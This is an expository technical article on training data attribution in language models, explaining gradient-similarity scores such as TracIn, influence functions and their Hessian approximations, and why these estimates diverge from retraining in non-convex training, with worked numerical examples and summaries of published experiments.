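# Gradient similarity as a measure of training influence in language models, and where it fails

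## Influence scores and the causal effects they stand for

Training data attribution research traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the behaviour may be one sentence the model wrote, a fact it got wrong, or its average error on a test. Researchers give each passage an influence score, which estimates how much it contributed to that behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of attribution, including choosing training data, tracing facts to their sources, and paying data owners for their share.

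*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea of training influence to the study of outliers in linear regression, where a single bad data point can shift the fitted line arbitrarily far. Koh and Liang brought the main statistical tool, the influence function, to neural networks in 2017.

The most reliable way to learn what a passage contributed is to delete it, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every passage is impractical for a large language model. Influence scores are a substitute, and the ones that need the least computation compare gradients, which training computes anyway. How well that comparison predicts the outcome of retraining depends on how retraining is defined and how much of the training process the comparison leaves out.

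### The parts of a training run

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, written as a vector θ. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss ℓ(θ, z) on a text z is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to z, so a lower loss means a higher probability. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ, z), is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

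Training moves the opposite way. In plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the training program draws an example (usually a batch of them), computes the gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

Here t counts the steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. From time to time the program saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. The query, q, is the output or test item whose causes an investigator wants to find. Most methods reduce it to a single number, usually the model's loss on that text, and this number also has a gradient.

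### What it can mean to remove an example

An influence score can be right or wrong only about a specific quantity, its target. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target from the approximation used to estimate it as a major lesson of recent work. Papers use several different targets and do not always specify which one.

Influence scores classically estimate the leave-one-out effect of a training example z, which is the query loss after training without z minus the query loss after training on the whole dataset. A positive effect means that z helped, though in some papers a positive score marks a harmful example. The effect of a group of examples can be defined the same way, but it need not equal the sum of the individual effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than that sum.

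Leave-one-out doesn't account for when the model trained on the example. Large language models often go through their data only once, so each example is used at a single step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, account for timing by removing the example only from the step that used it and replaying every other step with the same batches in the same order. They call the resulting change in query loss the trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO); a plainer name is step-specific removal. Two identical texts can have different step-specific effects if one came early in training and the other late.

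Chance is a further complication because a training run starts from random parameters and shuffles its data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing a sample from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes that distribution, and an investigator has to choose which feature of it to compare. The usual choice is the average over random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, but an average can hide other changes in the distribution. In a small regression problem from the paper, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree with one another far more.

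One can instead hold the seed fixed and ask about one particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue for this target with a decomposition of the error. Let f be the query result after retraining on the altered data and p the prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error splits into two parts:

average of (p − f)² = (p − average of f)² + variance of f

The variance comes from the seed alone, so no method that uses only the data can reduce it. Fixing the initialization and data order removes it and makes a perfect prediction possible in principle. An auditor who wants to know why a deployed model produced a certain sentence needs predictions for that one run, while a company deciding which data to license for its next model needs predictions of the average over runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that accurate single-run predictions, averaged over many seeds, also predict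 the average accurately.

*f-INE* (2025) compares the examples that three common scoring methods, including the influence function, select in repeated training runs, and finds large disagreements between runs that differ only in how the data is shuffled. In one of its tests, an example received a high score in a run that met it early and a much lower score in a run that met it late. Such disagreement is noise if the target is an example's average influence over runs, but it may be accurate if the target is its influence in a single run, since the example may really have mattered more in one run than in the other.

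### From one training step to gradient similarity

Gradient similarity follows from a short calculation, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, set out. Suppose that step t of plain SGD trains on the single example z. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the query loss afterwards:

ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ℓ(θₜ, q) + ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

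The SGD rule says that the parameters moved by −η ∇ℓ(θₜ, z). Putting this in and rearranging gives the drop in query loss that the step caused:

ℓ(θₜ, q) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ≈ η ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

The right-hand side is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Training on z lowers the query loss if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The expansion neglects terms of order η², but it can be very accurate for a single step. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss per step. Their measurement covers only the immediate effect of each step, before later steps act on the result. It also relies on plain SGD, and they say that other optimizers require a different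 formula.

To get from one step to a whole run, Garima and colleagues add up the contributions of all the steps that used z. They call the method TracIn. In its ideal form, with one example per step and the true change in loss in place of the approximation, the scores of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in query loss between the start and the end of training. With batches of b examples, each example gets its own dot product divided by b. Recomputing gradients at every step would amount to replaying the run, so the practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints, numbered i:

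TracIn(z, q) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, q)

The checkpoint version gives every example credit at every checkpoint, whether or not training used it around then. Garima and colleagues suggest interpreting the sum as the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint, and point out that one can therefore compute it for a text outside the training set. Such a text has a leave-one-out effect of zero, whatever its TracIn score.

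Even the ideal version of TracIn measures something different from the effect of removing an example. It divides up a fall in loss that happened in the actual run, whereas leave-one-out compares that run with another from which the example is missing. If a dataset contains two copies of a useful text, TracIn credits both, but the leave-one-out effect of either may be close to nothing because the model can still learn from the other. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn. It may well be one for sharing out credit, but it causes errors when predicting the effect of a deletion. Their main evidence for the method came from a third task, finding mislabelled images, where TracIn recovered more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking and rival methods recovered less than half.

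Many applications keep only one checkpoint, usually the final one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) call this version Grad-Dot in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. The final checkpoint is convenient, but in the digit experiments of Garima and colleagues, one from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores, because gradients shrink once the loss has flattened out.

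A common variant divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(z, q) = ∇ℓ(θ, z) · ∇ℓ(θ, q) / (‖∇ℓ(θ, z)‖ ‖∇ℓ(θ, q)‖)

Cosine normalization keeps examples with very large gradients from ranking at the top for every query. It also discards information about influence, since in plain SGD a larger gradient moves the parameters further. The library's developers note that normalization breaks the usual search for mislabelled data. That search ranks examples by their influence on themselves, but the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every example gets the same score.

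### The influence function

The influence function starts from the end of training. Assume that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over N examples. Now add a little extra weight ε to example z and let the minimum move. At the new minimum, θ̂(ε), the total gradient is zero:

∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ̂(ε), z) = 0

where L is the average training loss. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓ(θ̂, z) = 0, and hence

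dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, that is, how steeply the loss rises when the parameters leave the minimum in a given direction. Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, and the chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a shift in query loss:

effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇ℓ(θ̂, q) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)

Without H⁻¹ and the constant, this is the dot product of gradient similarity. The derivation assumes that there is a unique minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is true for neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in practice, researchers replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal so that an inverse always exists.

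The inverse is also the expensive part, because H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Three methods make it affordable:

- EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices that a computer can invert cheaply.
- TRAK compresses every gradient by a random projection to some thousands of numbers, computes the correction in that smaller space and averages over several trained models.
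- TrackStar projects the gradients, corrects them for curvature and scales them to unit length, so that its score is a curvature-corrected cosine.

A model with two parameters illustrates the correction. Let the query gradient be (1, 1) and let the Hessian be diagonal with entries 10 and 0.5, so the training loss curves sharply in the first parameter and gently in the second. Example A has gradient (3, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the first entry of each gradient by 10 and the second by 0.5. The last row omits the factor 1/N, which is the same for both examples.

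| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the query gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Curvature-corrected score | 0.3 | 2 |

The dot product scores A three times as high as B, and the cosine scores them equally. After the curvature correction, B scores more than six times as high as A. The ranking reverses because A acts in a steep direction, where changing the parameter quickly raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so A ends up moving it very little. B acts in a shallow direction, where changing the parameter barely raises that loss.

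The flip also appears over the course of training. Suppose that training continues by plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.05. In this model, each later step multiplies an earlier displacement by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature, which is 0.5 in the steep direction and 0.975 in the shallow one. Immediately after a single visit, the contributions of A and B to the query have a ratio of 3 to 1, the same as their gradient similarities. Twenty steps later, A's contribution has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size, and B's to 60%.

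Now suppose both examples return at every step. A's pushes add up to 3 × 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.3, and B's to 1 × 0.05 × (1 + 0.975 + …) = 2. These sums are the curvature-corrected scores. In this simple case, multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives the sum of many small pushes, each shrunk by later training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive a similar long-run connection under much weaker assumptions. Gradient similarity measures the size of a push but doesn't account for how much later training shrinks it.

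### Two linearizations

Gradient similarity and the influence function are both linear approximations, and they are easily confused with a third. In this third approximation, each training example i has a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss throughout training. The weight is 1 in ordinary training, and setting it to 0 removes the example. With the seed fixed, the weights determine the final parameters and therefore the query result f(w). One can then take the exact derivative of f with respect to wᵢ through every step of the run. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

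Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, write this derivative as a product of two factors:

∂f/∂wᵢ = (query gradient at the final parameters) · (∂θ/∂wᵢ)

The factor ∂θ/∂wᵢ describes how the final parameters would respond to a slight change in the weight of example i. Gradient similarity at the final checkpoint puts the example's own gradient in that place, with a minus sign and a step size. For plain SGD one can see exactly what this substitution drops. If training uses the example once, at step s of a run whose final parameters are θₘ, Wang and colleagues give the first-order effect of removing it as

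ηₛ ∇ℓ(θₘ, q) · (I − ηₘ₋₁Hₘ₋₁) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

where I is the identity matrix and each H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The chain of matrices carries the example's push through all of later training, as the factors 0.5 and 0.975 did in the two-parameter model. Following the update in this way is known as unrolling. Gradient similarity leaves out the whole chain, and at a final checkpoint it also evaluates the example's gradient at θₘ, although training used the gradient at θₛ.

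Even the exact derivative only approximates the effect of removing a training example, because removal changes the example's weight from 1 to 0, while a derivative describes an infinitesimal change. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that slightly different weights must not produce wildly different derivatives. They call the derivative the "exact influence function", but most of the field uses "influence function" for the formula with the inverse Hessian. The two agree when training reaches the minimum of a convex loss, a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point. They can differ greatly for a neural network, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

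### Rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score

Testing any of these scores requires retraining. The direct test computes leave-one-out effects one at a time, which takes a lot of compute and is fragile. For the *dattri* library, Deng and colleagues retrained two small digit classifiers 5,000 times each, once for every training image. All the scoring methods did better than chance on the linear classifier, but none worked well on the three-layer neural network. Deng and colleagues add that leave-one-out is a less informative test for such models.

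Most recent work removes random subsets instead and reports the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and record the query loss. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded losses, usually averaged over many queries. A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. A value of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

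Take four training texts whose scores, read as the predicted rise in query loss on removal, are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. Four retrained models, each missing two of the texts, give these results:

| Texts removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
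| 3 and 4 | −0.2 | −0.01 | 4 | 4 |

Without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of subsets. Here D is 2 and n is 4, which gives 0.8. The predictions are all several times too large, but this doesn't affect the LDS because it compares only ranks. A method with a high LDS may therefore still be badly wrong about how much the loss will change.

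The LDS also depends on other features of the test. Ilyas and Engstrom remove 1% of the data at a time, while the *dattri* benchmark retrains on random halves, a much larger change for a linear approximation to handle. Retraining with fresh seeds adds noise that limits the attainable score, and fixing the seed removes that limit. Chen and colleagues show that, when removal effects are roughly linear, the LDS for a query is close to the plain correlation between the estimated scores and the exact derivatives across all training examples. The LDS therefore tests a method on random mixtures of data. A random draw will almost never contain every text on one subject, so a good LDS is weak evidence that the method can predict the effect of deleting exactly those texts.

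Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested both linearizations this way on the same retrained models. They trained language models of 86 and 152 million parameters on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic, and attributed short stretches of the run. Dot products at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for the exact derivative. The models are small and most of the stretches come from a single seed, but both methods were tested on the same subsets, so the gap must come from the scores themselves. The rank correlation between two runs' scores for the same blocks of text never exceeded 0.09 when the runs differed in seed, batch size or optimizer.

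## Non-convex training and the limits of the theory

The inverse-Hessian formula is reliable when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, at every point, by at least some fixed amount. Such a loss has exactly one minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. The Hessian is invertible at the minimum, so every assumption behind the influence function holds. If the loss is also sufficiently smooth, removing one of N examples shifts the minimum by an amount of order 1/N, and the formula's error in estimating that shift is only of order 1/N².

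Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters is the standard convex case. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained such classifiers on two medical datasets and retrained them without single examples. Every source of disagreement between the influence function and retraining was zero to three decimal places.

Neural networks break all of these conditions. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data about equally well, and the starting point and the order of the data determine which one a run finds. The Hessian usually has no usable inverse, because most of its eigenvalues (the curvatures of the loss along the Hessian's principal directions) are close to zero and some are negative. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports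 an image classifier whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularization was on the order of 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make every direction curve upwards, and damping that strong would far outweigh the small curvatures. Developers also tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or avoid overfitting.

Schioppa and colleagues prove that a local version of the result holds without convexity, as long as the Hessian is invertible. If training has stopped at a point where the gradient is zero, the reweighted loss has exactly one zero-gradient point nearby, and the influence function gives its position to first order. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a new training run will reach that point.

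### A loss with two minima

A model with a single parameter shows how this can go wrong. Let the training loss be

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 − 0.01θ

The first term has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them at 0. The second term tilts the curve slightly down to the right. Training starts at θ = 0, where the gradient is −0.01, so gradient descent moves right and settles at about 1.005.

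Suppose that removing one example adds 0.02θ to the loss. The added term has gradient 0.02, and the curvature at 1.005 is 3θ² − 1, or about 2.03, so the influence function predicts a shift of −0.02/2.03, or about −0.01. The new loss has a minimum at 0.995, as predicted, but its gradient at 0 is now +0.01, so a new run from 0 moves left and ends at −1.005.

| Start of retraining | End with the example | End without it | Actual shift | Predicted shift |
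|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 | −1.005 | −2.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1.005 (the trained model) | 1.005 | 0.995 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The prediction is right for two of the starting points and wrong by a factor of 200 for the third. A better derivative wouldn't fix this error. Unrolling the run from 0 also gives −0.01, because an infinitesimal change in the example's weight leaves the run in the right-hand valley.

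Averaging over starting points reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Removing the example moves the top of the hump from −0.01 to 0.01, so only runs that start between those two values change valleys. If starting points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, that is 1% of runs, and the average shift is 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × (−2.01), or about −0.03, which is three times the prediction. The ratio is the same for an example with half the effect on the loss, because half as many runs change valleys and the shift within each valley also halves.

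A real network has a vast number of parameters, and we would need experiments to find out how often deleting one text would lead a training run to a different solution, because this example doesn't show that.

### Early tests on neural networks

When Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks, they reported a good match with retraining for an image classifier of 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far that success extended by correlating influence scores with the results of retraining without individual examples.

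They could compute the Hessian exactly for their smallest network, which classified iris flowers. With weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation after damping was 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, they used the test image with the highest loss for each network. The correlation was 0.87 for the small classifier that Koh and Liang had used and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

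The pattern wasn't uniform. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 when the model was trained with weight decay and 0.69 when it was trained without it. Results also depended heavily on the test image, and most of the correlations covered only the 40 training images with the highest scores.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Problems with the retrained models may explain this as much as problems with the scores. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes through the complete dataset, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting a single training image.

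Their retraining also avoided the problem in the two-valley example, because it started from the already trained parameters and ran for only a few per cent of the original number of steps, to save computation. The influence function should do well in such a test, but for deep networks it often did badly. In a smaller-scale check, retraining from scratch gave similar correlations. Three years later, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear. They re-examined the experiments, starting with cases where the convexity assumption holds.

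### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues had meanwhile proposed an explanation. They went from retraining to the influence function in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measured how much each change mattered:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the trained parameters. In the two-valley example it accounts for the whole error.
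- The proximity gap comes from damping, which for a constant λ is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² to the loss, where θₛ stands for the trained parameters, so the solution has to stay near them.
- The non-convergence gap arises because training stopped early. A model that continues training without one example also goes on learning from all the others, and this can change it far more than the missing example does.
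- The linearization error is the cost of replacing a curve by its slope.
- The solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They kept the starting point fixed, and kept the order of the data fixed for the length of the original run. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of the two networks on either side of each step.

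| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

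Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the models have outputs of different kinds and sizes. The last row is the language-modelling task, a two-layer Transformer trained for ten passes over a small corpus. Its non-convergence gap is the largest of the five, followed closely by the warm-start gap. The linearization and solver errors together make up only about 5% of the row's total, but that is a much larger share than for the image classifiers. The linearization error alone is about a sixth of the proximity gap.

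The approximations in the formula therefore account for only a small part of the problem, at least when removing one example from a small model's training data. The linearization error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed a large part of the dataset. Stronger weight decay reduced all five terms, which fits the high correlation that weight decay gave on the iris data. More damping reduced the solver and linearization errors but widened the proximity gap.

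### The proximal Bregman response function

If most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target, one can look for a target that the influence function does estimate well. Bae and colleagues define one and call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of example z, it is the parameter vector θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/N) ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term replaces the training loss. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from the trained model's output. It is never negative, and it is zero if the output hasn't changed. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. For next-token prediction, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The middle term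 raises the loss on z to undo what the model learned from z, and the last term is the damping penalty.

The damped influence function approximates this quantity for a simple reason. Without the middle term, the expression is smallest at θₛ, where both other terms are zero. The trained parameters are thus a true minimum of the new problem, even if training stopped long before it reached a minimum of the original loss. The curvature of the new problem at θₛ is G + λI. Here G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For the usual losses G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI always has an inverse. Repeating the derivation of the influence function at this minimum gives

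shift in parameters ≈ (1/N) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

This is the damped influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the full Hessian. The definition of the target now includes the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, so only the linearization and solver errors remain.

The experiments support this. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence scores and the change in test loss after retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. The correlation with the change under the PBRF was 0.52 for one network and between 0.76 and 0.99 for the other four. Each correlation was computed from only 20 deletions, but the difference is too large and consistent to be due to sampling error. For the Transformer, Bae and colleagues report the sizes of the gaps but not these correlations.

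Gradient similarity is the same construction with a very large λ. As λ grows, G + λI becomes almost equal to λI, and the damped score becomes proportional to the plain dot product of the two gradients. Gradient similarity at the final checkpoint therefore estimates the PBRF under a penalty so strong that the parameters can hardly move.

Damping serves as a numerical safeguard, but its size λ can also change which example appears more influential. In the two-parameter model with curvatures 10 and 0.5, example A scores 3/(10 + λ) and example B scores 1/(0.5 + λ), so B ranks higher when λ is below 4.25 and A ranks higher when λ is above it.

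### Whether the substitute target is good enough

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and so are not inherently fragile. Hammoudeh and Lowd repeat this assessment in their survey. Bae and colleagues add that the common uses of influence scores don't depend on exact retraining. They gave random labels to a tenth of a set of digit images, then ranked the images by their influence on themselves under the PBRF. The first fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions did about as well.

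Errors matter less in a search for wrong labels, because a person can check each candidate. An auditor often has no such check. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a model would still reproduce a passage if the developer had left the publisher's articles out of the corpus. The answer depends on a model that never saw those articles, but the PBRF starts from one that did and penalizes any change to its predictions on the training data. If the model learned a fact from one of the articles that also improved its predictions on other training texts, the penalty keeps those predictions close to their old values. Part of what the model learned from the article therefore remains after the article is removed, whereas a model trained from scratch without it could learn the fact only from other texts.

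The defence is convincing for the non-convergence gap, but less so for some of the others. Someone who asks what an article contributed does not want an answer dominated by the effects of extra training, and Bae and colleagues regard those effects as a nuisance. To test this, they continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference. On four small regression and image tasks, the rank correlation between this difference and the influence scores was between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with between −0.14 and 0.57 for ordinary continued training. So the scores do carry information about real training that starts from the finished model.

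The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because a model that never saw the article has to be trained from the beginning. In the Transformer, this gap was almost as large as the non-convergence gap. However, its size reflects more than the effect of deletion, because small differences between two long runs can grow for reasons that have little to do with the content of the missing example, and a distance between outputs includes that growth.

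The disagreement is unresolved. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists the violated assumptions among the theoretical reasons influence functions may fail for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard repairs to the Hessian shift the quantity being estimated away from the leave-one-out effect. They also describe that effect as an increasingly doubtful target, because it is sensitive to chance and can miss the combined effects of groups of examples.

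### Predictions that fade

Schioppa and colleagues attribute the main difficulty to the growth of small differences during training. In the two-valley example, the loss curves downwards around θ = 0, so the runs with and without the training example move apart. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance between them is 0.002 after one step, 0.03 after ten, 0.11 after twenty, and 2.01 by the time they reach the bottoms of their valleys.

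For a general network trained with SGD, they prove an upper limit on this distance. Let ε be the change in an example's weight and S the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. Then

distance between the two runs ≤ C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

where C limits how much the reweighting can change the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move. A first-order prediction needs the distance to stay roughly proportional to ε. The exponential permits it to become so large that the approximation breaks down.

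The actual distance may be smaller than the upper limit, so they also measured it. They continued training two partly trained models with extra weight on 16 examples, keeping the data order and all other random choices fixed. One was BERT, a language model they were fine-tuning to classify sentences as positive or negative, and the other was a ResNet learning to classify photographs. In both, the distance grew roughly exponentially, fast at first and then more slowly.

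In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues tested the scores themselves. Starting from a fixed checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and tracked how the loss on 16 test examples differed from that in a run with unchanged weights. For BERT, the scores correlated strongly with these differences after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. Different random seeds can't explain the decline, because the paired runs shared all their random choices.

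They conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. They also propose a way to correct a wrong prediction within this limit. They retrieve the 50 training examples that most supported the prediction, change their labels to the right answer for the test case, and fine-tune for at most 50 steps. This worked much better for BERT than relabelling random examples of the same class, but for the ResNet the success rate improved by only 2%.

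The fading was found in two training setups and may be faster or slower in others. Ilyas and Engstrom try to prevent this divergence by requiring that training respond smoothly to changes in the weights. When it occurs, a more accurate Hessian at the final checkpoint can't correct the prediction, because the error comes from the path that training takes afterwards. An auditor can therefore rely on these predictions more for a short fine-tuning run than for months of pretraining.

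### A distribution of runs as the target

Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the failed leave-one-out tests differently, calling leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". They argue that a method should be judged by how well it predicts the change in the distribution of trained models. A poor match with a single retrained model isn't evidence of failure if chance alone would have produced an equally large difference.

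A rough calculation shows how hard seed noise can make it to measure the effect of one example. Suppose the query loss varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and removing the example shifts the mean loss by δ. With n independent runs on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the shift to equal two standard errors, n must be 8(σ/δ)². If δ is a hundredth of σ, that means 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

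Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a justification for influence functions that does without convexity. They unroll an endless run of SGD, under these main conditions:

- the learning rate shrinks, but slowly enough that the steps could still add up to any distance;
- the run converges to a local minimum, and does so fast enough;
- the nonzero curvatures at such minima stay clear of zero;
- the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions, where the curvature is zero.

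Under these and some standard technical conditions, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function, with the inverse taken only over directions in which the loss curves. A component that depends on the run's history may remain in the flat directions. In a regression predicting the strength of concrete, the two sets of predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing to the query.

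This explains why a formula derived for convex problems can work for networks that have many minima, but the explanation has two limits. The correlation of 0.9 is between two linear approximations, not between an approximation and retrained models. The theorem also applies to training that repeatedly samples the same data until it converges, whereas training a large language model may use each text once and stop well before any minimum.

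Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose approximating the new distribution by shifting each trained model by its own influence function. In the two-valley example, this moves every run by −0.01 but leaves out the 1% of runs that change valleys, which account for two thirds of the change in the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that this kind of shift is close to the best possible for small changes in weight when SGD is replaced with an idealized distribution concentrated on the lowest points of the loss. The proof does not establish whether real training resembles that distribution closely enough for the result to apply.

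### Influence without an inverse Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also work with a distribution over parameters, but choose one that lets them avoid the Hessian altogether. Their distribution gives each parameter vector a probability that falls as its training loss rises and as it moves away from the trained model. For a distribution of this form, a standard result from statistical physics gives the effect of an example's weight on the average query loss:

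∂ E[ℓ(θ, q)] / ∂wᵢ = −Cov(ℓ(θ, zᵢ), ℓ(θ, q))

E and Cov are the average and covariance over the distribution. If the losses on a training text and the query tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, giving the text more weight lowers the query loss.

The link with the older formula appears when one approximates the distribution by a bell curve around the trained parameters. Its covariance matrix is then (H + γI)⁻¹, where γ sets the strength of the pull towards the trained model and H is now the Hessian of the summed training loss. To first order, a small displacement Δ changes the two losses by ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ) · Δ and ∇ℓ(θ, q) · Δ. The covariance of these changes is

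∇ℓ(θ, q) · (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

which is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The full covariance also includes higher-order terms, such as the effect of the curvature of the two individual losses, and it exists even if H has no inverse.

To estimate it, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained model and take many small steps that combine a gradient step, a pull back towards the starting point and random noise. They record the losses on all the training and query texts along the way, then compute the covariances. The method doesn't require factorizing large matrices and works for any differentiable architecture. However, each sample requires evaluating every text again, so the amount of computation grows with the number of samples.

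They tested the Bayesian method's scores by retraining a small image classifier on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Its LDS matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error and was consistently higher than that of gradient similarity or TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small model. In a separate comparison of running times, with 400 training texts and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models, but that comparison didn't include retraining. In retraining tests that fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

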